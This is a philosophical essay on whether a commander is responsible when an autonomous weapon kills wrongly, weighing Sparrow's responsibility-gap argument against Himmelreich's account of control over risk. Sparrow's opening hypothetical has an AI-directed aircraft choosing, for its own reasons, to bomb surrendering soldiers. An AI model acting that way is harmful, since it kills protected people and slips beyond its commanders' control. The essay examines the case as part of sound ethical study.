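# Himmelreich's "Responsibility for Killer Robots": can a commander answer for what an autonomous weapon does?

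## Sparrow's argument that no one is responsible

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. Since the 2000s, philosophers have disagreed about who is responsible when such a weapon kills people it should not have killed. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) answered that nobody is, or at least that nobody can fairly be held responsible, and concluded that using these weapons in war is wrong. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) replied that the commander who deploys the weapon controls a risk of harm, so lack of control is not a reason to think that no one is responsible.

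Sparrow starts from an imagined case in which an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and threaten nobody. Sparrow stipulates that the machine did not malfunction, mistake its target or misread its orders, and that it attacked with full knowledge of the situation. It had reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it meant to frighten the enemy troops who were watching, or to avenge other robots. Sparrow says in a note that these reasons need not be thoughts in the machine and may be an observer's description of a calculation over factors such as friendly losses and enemy morale. A human who did the same would immediately be charged with a war crime.

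Weapons that merely steer themselves towards a target raise no new question, in Sparrow's view. His subject is a future weapon that forms and revises its own beliefs, learns from experience, and acts on reasons of its own. About that weapon he argues as follows:

1. Fighting a just war requires that it be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
2. It is not fair to hold the programmers responsible for an attack that the weapon itself chose to make.
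3. It is not fair to hold the commanding officer responsible for that attack.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because no one could punish it.
5. So no one can fairly be responsible, and it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

The opening premise belongs to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct within a war. Sparrow gives several grounds for it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. The rules of war also need someone to apply to, since a rule against attacking civilians has little force if nobody is responsible for the attacks that break it. Because accidents happen, Sparrow does not require that someone be responsible for every death in war. His requirement rules out a weapon only if the weapon's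 nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. The premises about programmer, officer and machine therefore have to rest on the nature of the weapon and not on bad luck.

The programmers are the easiest to excuse. They are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If the manufacturer warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, which is part of what "autonomous" means. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

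Sparrow argues that the machine is not responsible because it cannot be punished. He ties moral responsibility to blame and praise, and these to punishment and reward, so a thing can be guilty only if one can at least imagine punishing it. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up, damaging it or destroying it might look like punishment. But Sparrow holds that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. Friction in unoiled gears, for example, would not satisfy a grieving relative. One of his tests is whether people who discovered that they had punished an innocent machine would feel they had done it a serious wrong. If they would not, the treatment was not punishment. A machine that passed this test would be a moral person, whose destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, and this would defeat the purpose of sending robots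 in place of soldiers. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever pass. One could dispute the link between responsibility and suffering, but Himmelreich accepts that the weapon is not responsible, so his disagreement with Sparrow does not depend on that link.

### The commanding officer

The officer who ordered the weapon into action is the hardest candidate to rule out, and the one that armed forces prefer. In the analogy Sparrow gives for holding this officer responsible, an officer orders long-range artillery to fire, knowing that some shells may land off target. That officer accepts the risk and remains responsible for the decision to fire if a shell kills people whom nobody meant to kill. Sparrow concedes that the analogy may be close enough if an autonomous weapon is just a weapon whose behaviour nobody can always predict.

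Sparrow replies that autonomy must be more than unpredictability. If it were only that, an officer should have less confidence that a more autonomous weapon will attack the intended targets. But people normally think of smart weapons as more reliable than dumb ones, and some hope that future versions will tell soldiers from civilians. A weapon can apparently become more autonomous and more reliable at the same time. On Sparrow's account, an autonomous weapon differs from a shell because it chooses its own targets. Its orders influence what it does but do not determine it, so it could attack the wrong people even if it very probably will not. Holding the officer responsible then means blaming the officer for decisions that the officer did not control. This worry grows as weapons become more autonomous, and Sparrow concludes that at some point it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible.

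Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the claim that an autonomous weapon could do otherwise than it does. He admits that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious", since explaining it would take a theory of free will. A reader who doubts that a machine could do otherwise, in any sense in which a shell could not, still has no clear reason to give up the artillery analogy.

Sparrow's argument draws on two ideas, control and authorship. On authorship, he says early on that an autonomous agent's actions stem from its own ends, and that this rules out holding anyone else responsible for them. But he allows in a note that other people can share responsibility by creating the circumstances in which the agent acts. An officer who arms a weapon and sends it over a battlefield has plainly done that. The softened principle therefore does not clear the officer of responsibility, so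 the argument has to depend mostly on control.

Another of Sparrow's notes creates a difficulty for his argument. He observes that people readily hold the user of a weapon of mass destruction responsible for all the deaths it causes, because the user should expect to kill non-combatants and there is no other plausible candidate. He suggests that neither reason may hold for an autonomous weapon. But if the machine cannot be responsible, and the programmers are not, it is hard to see who other than the user would be a plausible candidate.

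Sparrow's best support for the idea that something can escape an officer's control without being responsible itself is a comparison with child soldiers. Children make decisions and act on them, and they are far more autonomous than any robot that existed in 2007. Yet they do not understand the full moral significance of what they do, so they are not appropriate targets of punishment. Sparrow thinks they are still autonomous enough that the adults who order them into action do not control them, even when they are reliable. A child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person but might not, and Sparrow thinks that possibility comes with the capacity to act at all. He describes a region of autonomy with fuzzy edges. Things below it have so little autonomy that responsibility passes straight to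 whoever used them, and those above it are full moral agents. Children are in between, and Sparrow expects machines to enter this region but not to become full moral agents.

Thomas Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that the region exists but deny that child soldiers support Sparrow's argument. Their example is the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. They hold that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are unambiguously responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving someone a tool they lack the competence to use is negligence, as when an adult hands a learner the car keys and stays at home. They contrast this with the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, then no one was fully responsible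 for that death.

This seems right about child armies, and it damages Sparrow's comparison, because the adults' lack of control over each shot does not excuse them. Negligence explains why Kony is responsible, but it may not be negligent to send out a weapon that careful testing has shown to be more reliable than soldiers. We would then need another explanation of why the officer is responsible, which Himmelreich tries to supply.

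Sparrow concludes that no one can justly be held responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes, which leaves an army with a dilemma. If the army insists that the officer is responsible, it meets its obligation to the enemy but sometimes punishes its own officers for actions they had no control over. If it spares the officers, no one is responsible for the deaths. Deploying the weapon is therefore unfair either to the potential victims or to the officer.

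Sparrow was more cautious in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he called his 2007 argument controversial and suspected that it depends on a rich and demanding idea of autonomy. Some of the "autonomous" weapons then in development seemed likely to have no agency, and he thought they arguably just transmit the intentions of whoever commands their use. If so, the 2007 argument does not apply to them.

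### Himmelreich's reconstruction

The term "responsibility gap" predates Sparrow's paper. Andreas Matthias introduced it in 2004, in *The responsibility gap*, for machines that keep learning while they work. Most of his examples are civilian, such as an elevator system that learns a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor. An operator is ordinarily responsible for a machine because the manual specifies what it will do, which gives the operator control. Matthias argues that when a machine changes its own rules in use, nobody has enough control to be responsible for what it does. He also denies that statistics could fill the gap. Knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best doesn't rule out errors, so he thinks it doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. Himmelreich takes nearly the opposite view, that control over a range of possible outcomes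 is enough to help make a commander responsible.

Simpson and Müller point out that Matthias's and Sparrow's responsibility gaps differ slightly. Matthias's arises wherever a machine's adaptation makes it less than fully predictable, while Sparrow's arises only where the machine is autonomous enough that other people are excused but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. Himmelreich treats both writers as defending a single argument and illustrates it with a simpler case. A commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and the drone misidentifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets and bombs them. This drone makes a mistake, whereas Sparrow's weapon acts knowingly, and Himmelreich returns to that difference late in his paper.

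Himmelreich assumes that the drone is what he calls a merely minimal agent, which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be morally responsible. It decides only in the thin sense that a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. This assumption avoids Sparrow's trouble with free will because the argument no longer relies on a mysterious "could". Organisations may be merely minimal agents too, which is why similar responsibility gaps appear in the philosophy of group agency.

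Himmelreich knew of no definition of a responsibility gap in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions, so he proposed one. On his account there is such a gap exactly when three things are true of some act *x*:

1. a merely minimal agent does *x*;
2. no one is responsible for *x*;
3. a human person who did *x* would be responsible for *x*.

The requirement of a minimal agent excludes floods and landslides, which also kill people without anyone being responsible but do not seem troubling in the same way. The comparison with a human captures the sense that something is missing, because someone would normally be responsible if a human did the same thing. In the drone case, *x* is the bombing of the soldiers. Himmelreich's definition will again raise the question of whether his own answer leaves someone responsible for the bombing itself.

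He then narrows the candidates to the weapon and the commander. (Other writers have proposed developers and politicians, or responsibility that several people share, and anyone who accepts such a proposal can already avoid the gap.) The weapon is ruled out because it is a merely minimal agent. The argument that the commander is not responsible has two premises: a person is responsible for something only if they had control over it (the control condition), and the commander had no control, or too little, over the bombing.

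Himmelreich grants the control condition for the sake of argument and attacks the claim that the commander lacks the relevant control. He also grants that responsibility gaps are morally problematic, at least for autonomous weapons, though he has doubts because his definition of a gap seems to cover too much. Animals are also merely minimal agents, so a bear that kills a hiker creates a responsibility gap by the same three conditions, and few people would say that this raises a special moral problem. If gaps are not troubling as such, Sparrow needs a further reason why they are troubling in war. Sparrow's remarks about respect for the enemy and the rules of war offer some, but Himmelreich does not pursue the matter. His reply is meant to work even if the gap would be as bad as Sparrow says.

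Himmelreich uses "responsible" in a backward-looking sense, in which people acquire responsibility through what they have done or brought about, and it permits others to react to them in certain ways. He does not mean the forward-looking sense, in which an officer has a responsibility to manage a risk. Backward-looking responsibility has three aspects. Attributability concerns what an act reveals about a person's character or commitments. Answerability is being open to a justified demand to explain, and perhaps apologise for, what one did. Accountability is being open to blame, praise or resentment for it. Himmelreich takes the distinction from David Shoemaker, who in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) treats these as distinct conceptions of responsibility. Himmelreich calls them "aspects" so as not to take sides on whether there is one kind of responsibility or several.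 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, other philosophers use "answerability" for rather different views.

The distinction matters because Himmelreich assumes that a person can be responsible without being blameworthy. A commander might owe an explanation, and even an apology, yet deserve no blame. Sparrow has accountability in mind when he says that a machine cannot be punished and that an officer might be punished unfairly. But he requires a responsible person partly on the grounds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to learn who was responsible and why they did it. An answerable commander could tell them at least part of that. Whether this would be enough for a just war depends on how far Sparrow's requirement is a demand for an answer rather than for someone to punish.

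## What a commander controls

Sparrow and Matthias deny that a commander has enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for what it does, while several other writers think that commanders do have control. Himmelreich tries to settle the matter by defining the word. On his definition, which he calls robust tracking control, a person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order that the person can give;
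2. if the person gave that order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
3. if the person did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

"Order" here includes any description of a mission that a weapon's software can read. The outcome need not match the purpose of the order, so a person can control an outcome that nobody intended. The outcome can also be a disjunction, so a person can control whether "either this or that" happens without controlling which.

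The words "in all relevantly similar situations" make the definition robust. On the standard logic of such conditionals, "if the officer gave the order, the bridge would fall" is true whenever the officer gives the order and the bridge falls, even if the hit is a fluke. Himmelreich also requires the bridge to fall in every relevantly similar situation in which the officer gives the order.

Raising the probability of an outcome is therefore not enough for control. Suppose an officer's order to send a patrol into a valley raises the chance of a firefight there from 30% to 100% (the numbers are invented). The order guarantees a firefight, but there might have been one anyway, so the officer does not control whether one happens. If the order instead raises the chance from 0% to 30%, the officer can prevent a firefight by holding the patrol back but cannot guarantee one by sending it. Control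 requires, roughly, that the outcome have a probability of 100% with the order and 0% without it.

### Two orders

Himmelreich first applies the definition of control to a simple case, Command 1. A commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb an enemy compound at a specific time, and the weapon does so. If the weapon is reliable, it would bomb the compound in all relevantly similar situations in which the commander gave the order, and it would not bomb it otherwise. So the commander controls whether the weapon bombs the compound. Commanders therefore do not always lack control over what autonomous weapons do.

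Sparrow could accept this. He worries about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas in Command 1 the commander picks the target and the weapon only carries out the attack.

In Command 2 the weapon chooses the target. The commander orders it to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and nobody stays in contact with it. It finds a possible target that it must attack immediately or not at all, correctly identifies the target as legitimate, and attacks. The commander still does not control whether the weapon bombs this particular target, because in some similar situations the same order would lead it to attack something else, or nothing. The commander loses this control by delegating the choice, and would lose it even if the weapon never made a mistake.

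According to Himmelreich, the commander does control something more abstract. He distinguishes two outcomes:

- Outcome A: the weapon bombs this particular target.
- Outcome B: the weapon bombs some target or bombs none.

A is a particular outcome, while B is a probabilistic outcome, meaning one described by its range of possibilities. The possible situations in which A occurs are a subset of those in which B occurs. If the commander gives the order, the weapon might bomb something; otherwise it would bomb nothing. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controls B but not A, and he concludes the same about the drone that bombs surrendering soldiers.

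These verdicts depend on which situations count as relevantly similar, which Himmelreich leaves open. If a situation has to match the actual one in every detail, then a deterministic weapon would bomb the same soldiers every time, and the commander would control the bombing. If situations in which the bomb fails to release also count, then even the commander in Command 1 lacks control over whether the weapon bombs the compound. To get his results, Himmelreich has to include situations in which the enemy moves differently but exclude those in which the weapon breaks down. That seems reasonable, since a commander who gives an order usually knows roughly how reliable the weapon is but not where each soldier will be. However, it makes a commander's control depend partly on what the commander could know.

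To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that two of 100 similar missions end in an unlawful strike. The two strikes hit different people, and neither would happen without the commander's order.

| Outcome | Frequency with the order | Frequency without it | Does the commander control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone unlawfully bombs these particular people | 1 in 100 | 0 | No |
| The drone carries out some unlawful strike | 2 in 100 | 0 | No |
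| The drone flies a mission with a 2% risk of an unlawful strike | 100 in 100 | 0 | Yes |

The commander can prevent an unlawful strike by keeping the drone on the ground. But to control whether one occurs, the commander would also have to be able to guarantee one by sending the drone out, and 98 missions out of 100 involve no unlawful strike. The commander does decide whether to run a mission that carries the 2% risk.

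### Is this only control over deployment?

As worded, outcome B ("the weapon bombs some target or bombs none") is true whatever happens, even if the weapon never leaves its hangar. An outcome that occurs with or without the order fails the definition, so the commander would not control B either. Himmelreich avoids this problem by stipulating, once in the text and again in a note, that both outcomes include the weapon's deployment. At one point he also describes B as deployment followed by the bombing of some target, which leaves out the possibility that the weapon bombs nothing. He cannot mean this, because a weapon on patrol may find nothing to attack, so the order would not guarantee B.

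Once B includes deployment, it turns out to be the same thing as deployment. Let *D* be the set of situations in which the commander deploys the weapon, and *T* the set in which the weapon bombs a target. Then B is the part of *D* that lies either inside *T* or outside it:

B = *D* ∩ (*T* ∪ not-*T*) = *D*

Control over outcome B is therefore control over whether to deploy the weapon, and nothing more.

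Himmelreich may need to show only that commanders control deployment, even if one could object that nobody in this debate denies this and that he has given a technical name to something obvious. The argument he is answering has to show that a lack of control excuses the commander. If deploying the weapon is dangerous, the commander controls something dangerous. Sparrow would then have to explain why that control does not count, and it is not enough to point out that the commander did not control what the weapon did next.

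A drawback of this reply is that a commander has the same control over deployment whether the mission carries no risk of an unlawful strike, a 2% risk or a 20% risk. The risk, not the control, makes one deployment more serious than another. And because B contains everything that could follow from deployment, it includes one-in-a-billion accidents as well as ordinary targeting errors. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still be part of a probabilistic outcome, but his definition sets no lower limit. So the argument can remove an excuse, but it doesn't establish which deployments a commander has to answer for, let alone whether control of a risk makes the commander responsible for a death.

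### Meaningful human control

The usual demand in the policy debate is that autonomous weapons remain under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that has campaigned for limits on these weapons. For some years there was no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), and Himmelreich presents his own definition as an alternative to theirs.

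Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, the system should detect children near a target and behave accordingly. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that other people may legitimately react to that person because of its effects.

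Both accounts borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a belief is knowledge only if it would follow the truth in other possible situations. Himmelreich requires the outcome to follow the commander's order, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the weapon's behaviour to follow moral reasons. They use an image classifier to show how a system can get the right result for the wrong reason. The classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background, so it would have taken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Similarly, a drone might spare surrendering soldiers only because they were standing still, and bomb the next group that surrendered while walking.

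The two accounts can disagree about the drone that bombs surrendering soldiers. A weapon that cannot recognise a surrender is unable to respond to one of the most important moral reasons in war, so it would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition in any setting where people might surrender. On Himmelreich's definition, the commander controls the deployment even if the weapon tells targets apart badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robotic systems of 2018 failed their test because they could not follow the legal requirements of necessity, discrimination and proportionality. But they do not require a human to approve each attack, and they allow that future highly autonomous weapons could pass.

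Himmelreich says that his definition is harder for a commander to satisfy than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, and that he therefore concedes more to Sparrow than they do. This concession is smaller than it looks. The link he requires between order and outcome is very strict, but he applies it to deployment, which any commander with a working launch procedure controls.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a case that they think arguably involves a responsibility gap. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders know that these decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. Nobody has both kinds of understanding that the tracing condition requires. The commanders still control deployment, so any gap comes from what people failed to understand, not from a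 lack of robust tracking control.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that the tracking condition is too demanding. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at the temperature he finds comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater and the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat did not respond to the moral reason to keep the room warm, but Wood maintains that he controlled it and that the failure was his. Similarly, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but not where the bullets land.

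This is close to Himmelreich's position, but Wood helps with the problem about deployment by pointing out that commanders can usually do more than choose whether to deploy a weapon. Before launch they can restrict where and for how long it operates, limit its ammunition, and specify what its sensors must detect before it attacks. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations, and that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm vehicles. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be driving tractors.

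Suppose that in the invented example a night launch cuts the risk of an unlawful strike from 2% to 0.5%. The commander then controls whether there is a mission with a 2% risk, one with a 0.5% risk, or none. We can ask the commander why the drone flew by day, as well as why it flew at all. Outcome B doesn't distinguish the two missions, since "some target or none" is equally true of both. Himmelreich's account would be better if a probabilistic outcome included the probabilities as well as the possibilities.

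In his solution, Wood assumes that the people who deploy the weapon are competent and act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Sparrow and Matthias, however, were concerned with machines that learn. Restrictions on range and ammunition would still limit a weapon that learns in the field, but tests before launch would be a poorer guide to how it chose targets within those limits. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, points out that a weapon may be fairly predictable if it cannot learn during a mission. He treats control as a matter of degree, whereas on Himmelreich's definition a person either has control or does not.

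### Two idealisations

To simplify the commander's situation, Himmelreich assumes that people at each level of the military hierarchy have domains of control that do not overlap, so no second commander is in charge of the same region. He also restricts his claim to commanders who have a real choice whether to deploy the weapon, where deploying it risks harm and not deploying it carries no such risk.

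The assumption about separate domains matters when two officers can each launch the drone and each would launch it if the other did not. The drone then flies whatever either officer does alone, so neither passes the test for controlling whether it flies. If failing the test meant lacking control, an army could, absurdly, free its officers of control by giving each of them a deputy. Nobody would excuse the officer who launched the drone just because a deputy was ready to do it.

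Himmelreich could answer that he offers his definition only as a sufficient condition for control, so an officer who fails it may still have control in some other sense. But he cannot consistently say this while inferring from the definition that the commander in Command 2 does not control the particular bombing, because that inference treats the definition as a necessary condition too. His reply to Sparrow still works, since it needs only the claim that the commander controls deployment, and Sparrow already believes that the commander does not control the bombing. But the definition alone is not enough to determine who has control when several people could have given the order.

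The commander's rank also matters. If each mission carries an independent 2% risk of an unlawful strike, a general who orders 100 missions takes a risk of about 87% that at least one such strike will occur (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). On the strict definition, the general still does not control whether an unlawful strike occurs, but comes much closer to doing so than the officer who sends out a single drone.

This might suggest looking for responsibility in the organisation. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, argues that individuals cannot be responsible in every case, and proposes assigning responsibilities to group agents within the military-industrial complex and to the complex as a whole. This might close the gap or at least reduce the problems it causes. But if organisations are only minimal agents, as Himmelreich thinks plausible, they can no more be responsible than the drone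 can. By 2024 Taylor was more doubtful about collective solutions, arguing that existing models of collective responsibility either do not fit the use of AI or do not remove the problems that people associate with an absence of responsibility.

In a short commentary answering Taylor, Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases one or more people will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. He is probably right about the decision, since an army can usually find out who gave an order. But Sparrow disputes whether the same people are responsible for everything that follows. Taylor replied to Wood in *Responsibility for What?* (2024).

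Miller's account of shared responsibility does not require an army to be a moral agent. In one of his examples, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies video of him, the crew's commander gives the order, and an operator fires. These people act together for a shared end. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the death. We could say something similar about a general who orders a campaign and the officers who launch its drones. Command 2 is harder because the weapon identifies the target, as the crew does in Miller's example. Miller believes that armies should not have weapons that no human can override once they are active.

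The other simplification, that only deployment carries a risk, excludes many real decisions. A commander who keeps the drone on the ground may have to send soldiers who make more mistakes, or leave a village undefended. Suppose the commander has to send either the drone, with a 2% risk of an unlawful strike, or a human patrol, with a 3% risk (the numbers are again invented). The commander controls which of these risks to take, but not whether there is a risk at all. The argument about control therefore extends to this case, provided that we describe the outcome as a specific risk and not as risk in general. The commander can also better justify sending the drone, because it was the safer option.

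That justification can become too comfortable. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military AI and human command, warns that leaders may be tempted to treat a machine's outputs as "moral insulation". Confidence scores and validation procedures can make an attack feel technically authorised, so that nobody feels it is their own act. A commander who sees "2% against 3%" on a screen might feel that the decision was not theirs. But someone had to accept those figures, and someone had to judge that there was no better option, such as waiting until dark.

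## Responsible for the risk or for the killing

Many people would want to say that the commander is responsible for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers, and not just for sending out the drone. Himmelreich shows that this judgement conflicts with two claims he has granted to Sparrow:

1. The commander does not control outcome A, the bombing of these particular soldiers.
2. A person is responsible for something only if they had control over it.
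3. The commander is responsible for outcome A.

If the commander is responsible for the bombing, then by the control condition the commander controlled it, which contradicts the first claim. The three claims therefore can't all be true, though any two can.

Sparrow accepts the first two claims and concludes that the commander is not responsible for the bombing. Himmelreich draws the same conclusion but, unlike Sparrow, thinks it is enough that the commander is responsible for something else. He points out that other philosophers would reject one of the first two claims and hold the commander responsible for the bombing.

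### Holding the commander responsible for the bombing

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza would deny that the commander lacks control. They argue that responsibility requires only guidance control, not regulative control. Regulative control is roughly the power to bring about either of two outcomes, while guidance control is roughly acting from one's own capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. Himmelreich modelled his own definition on regulative control, which is more demanding, but he accepts that the commander seems to have guidance control over the bombing. After all, the commander weighed up the mission, chose to order it, and could have prevented the bombing by keeping the drone on the ground. Sparrow could reply that the commander's reasons guided the decision to deploy the drone but not the drone's choice of target. Anyone who appeals to guidance control therefore has to explain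 why guiding the decision extends to what another agent then chose.

Several groups of philosophers reject the control condition instead. One group believes in resultant moral luck, the view that people can be responsible for how things turn out even when this was beyond their control. Suppose two commanders send identical drones on equally risky missions, and one drone bombs surrendering soldiers while the other finds nothing to attack. These philosophers can hold the first commander responsible for several deaths and the second for none.

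Tracing theorists reach a similar result by looking at earlier events. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is responsible for the crash because the driver chose to drink before driving. Likewise, we can trace the bombing to the decision to deploy the drone. Himmelreich considers whether the gap might return in a weaker form, since the commander would be only derivatively responsible for the bombing. He answers that on a tracing theory all responsibility is derivative, so autonomous weapons raise no special problem. "All" seems too strong, because the driver controlled the drinking directly, but Himmelreich is right that derivative responsibility for harm is common. Tracing theorists rely on the same facts as he does, that the commander controlled the deployment and that the bombing resulted from it, but they allow responsibility to extend to the bombing.

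Susan Wolf and Angela Smith hold that people are responsible for what reflects their judgements, whether or not they control it voluntarily. Himmelreich expects philosophers with this view to hold the commander responsible for the bombing insofar as it reflects the commander's judgements and attitudes. This seems right for a reckless commander but is less clear for a careful one who did everything possible to protect surrendering soldiers.

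Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), gives an account that would also cover the careful commander. He argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every reasonable precaution. It would be callous of the driver to treat the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to ask him to explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. A short answer may be enough. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do after the accident, and says the argument is not conclusive. Shoemaker, from whom Himmelreich takes the notion of answerability, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect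 the driver's judgement.

If Kiener is right, a commander who had a duty to guard against unlawful strikes could be answerable for the deaths themselves. Someone would still have to show that the commander caused them, even though the weapon chose the target. Kiener is lenient about this requirement. He thinks many people are usually responsible when an AI system does harm, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many.

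### Random Killing

Himmelreich instead denies that the commander is responsible for outcome A. "Internalists" about responsibility would agree, because they think people are responsible only for things like their choices and attitudes, never for outcomes in the world. Himmelreich is not an internalist, since he thinks the commander can be responsible for an outcome as long as it is probabilistic. His approach has the advantage of granting Sparrow both the control condition and a demanding definition of control. But he then has to explain why it seems so natural to hold the commander responsible for the bombing.

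Himmelreich's explanation is that we confuse two questions. Whether the commander has to answer for something, or deserves blame, is a normative question. What exactly the commander has to answer for is a question about the metaphysics of responsibility. Himmelreich thinks our intuitions are clear about the first question but not the second. When we demand an answer from the commander, we can take ourselves to be asking why the commander took the risk. He adds that people often speak of someone being responsible for taking a risk, so ordinary language does not count against his view.

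Himmelreich illustrates this with a case called Random Killing. A killer has two victims at his mercy and operates a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. Victim 1 dies. The killer did not control whether victim 1 died, because in some similar situations the machine would have killed victim 2, but he did control whether one of them died. Himmelreich says this control partly grounds the killer's responsibility, and that we can judge and treat the killer as we would have wanted anyway. He even allows that the sentence "the killer is responsible for victim 1's death" might be true, depending on how such sentences work.

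If that last concession is literally true, the killer is responsible for a particular outcome that he did not control, and the control condition is false as stated. Himmelreich could weaken the condition to require control only over something suitably related to the harm. But this would be close to a tracing theory, and he would no longer have a reason to deny that the commander is responsible for the bombing.

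Himmelreich acknowledges that the killer in Random Killing has bad intentions while the commander may have good ones, which matters a great deal for blame. He does not discuss another difference, that someone is certain to die in Random Killing. The killer controls whether a killing takes place, but the commander does not control whether an unlawful killing takes place, because the drone might not kill anyone.

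To test whether the certainty of a death matters, suppose instead that in 100 runs the machine kills victim 1 once, victim 2 once, and nobody in the other 98. The killer runs it once, and victim 1 dies. He still seems plainly responsible, although he controlled only a 2% risk of a death. So his responsibility does not depend on a death being certain, and to that extent the analogy holds.

In the changed case, however, both victims may survive. The killer has then done something terrible, but there is no death for him to be responsible for. If he is responsible only for the risk, he is responsible for the same thing whether or not anyone dies. This issue doesn't arise in the original case, where every run kills someone, but it does arise for the two commanders with identical drones. Himmelreich says in a note that he is not claiming that outcomes affect a person's responsibility. On his account,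 therefore, the commander whose drone killed surrendering soldiers seems to be responsible for the same thing as the commander whose drone found nothing.

Himmelreich could answer that the outcome determines who is entitled to an explanation, not what the explanation is about. He suggests that a commander may have to apologise to the people harmed. The families of the dead soldiers could then demand an account of the risk in a way that other people could not. This is a reasonable answer, but the families would probably think they were asking about a death. Himmelreich also quotes R. A. Duff's remark that "we must answer for the harms that we cause", even when we cause them by accident. Duff's remark is about harms, not risks, so it fits Kiener's view better than Himmelreich's.

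### Does a gap remain?

The drone case appears to meet all three conditions in Himmelreich's own definition of a responsibility gap. The drone is a merely minimal agent, and it bombed the soldiers. A pilot who bombed them would normally be responsible. Himmelreich concludes that the commander is responsible in a serious way but "not responsible for the bombing as such". If no one else is a candidate, no one is responsible for the bombing.

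This is the main difficulty for Himmelreich's argument. He concludes that autonomous weapons raise several serious moral problems but that the responsibility gap is not one of them, and this conclusion does not follow. He also makes a more modest claim, that a lack of control is not why gaps might arise. But his own reason for denying that the commander is responsible for the bombing is that the commander did not control it.

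An internalist could avoid the difficulty by saying that a human pilot would also be responsible only for choosing to attack, not for the bombing. Using a drone instead of a pilot would then create no gap in responsibility. But Himmelreich is not an internalist, and by his definition a pilot who aims reliable bombs at these soldiers controls whether they die.

A better reply is to stop insisting on the definition and ask why we want someone to be responsible. Himmelreich already suspects that his definition is too broad, since it also covers bears. The soldiers' families want to know who sent the drone, why, and what that person did to prevent mistakes. They may want an apology. An army needs to be able to discipline a reckless officer, and the rules of war must apply to someone. All of this is still possible if the commander answers for the risk. If a gap remains, it may not be worth worrying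 about.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon draw a distinction that makes this reply harder for Himmelreich to use. On some theories, facts about who is responsible determine whom we may hold responsible, while on others, inspired by P. F. Strawson, our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible. Someone with a Strawsonian theory could say that if we may properly demand an explanation and an apology from the commander for the bombing, then the commander is responsible for it. But Oimann and Tollon place Himmelreich in the first group, so he can't infer that nothing is missing just because our practices can continue as before. He can only argue that whatever is missing makes no practical difference.

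A commander's responsibility for the risk may be enough to meet Sparrow's demand that it be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in a war. In his artillery analogy, Sparrow accepts that the officer is responsible for the decision to fire. That officer cannot explain why a stray shell hit one house and not the one next door. If responsibility for the decision is enough for artillery, Sparrow needs a reason to demand more for autonomous weapons.

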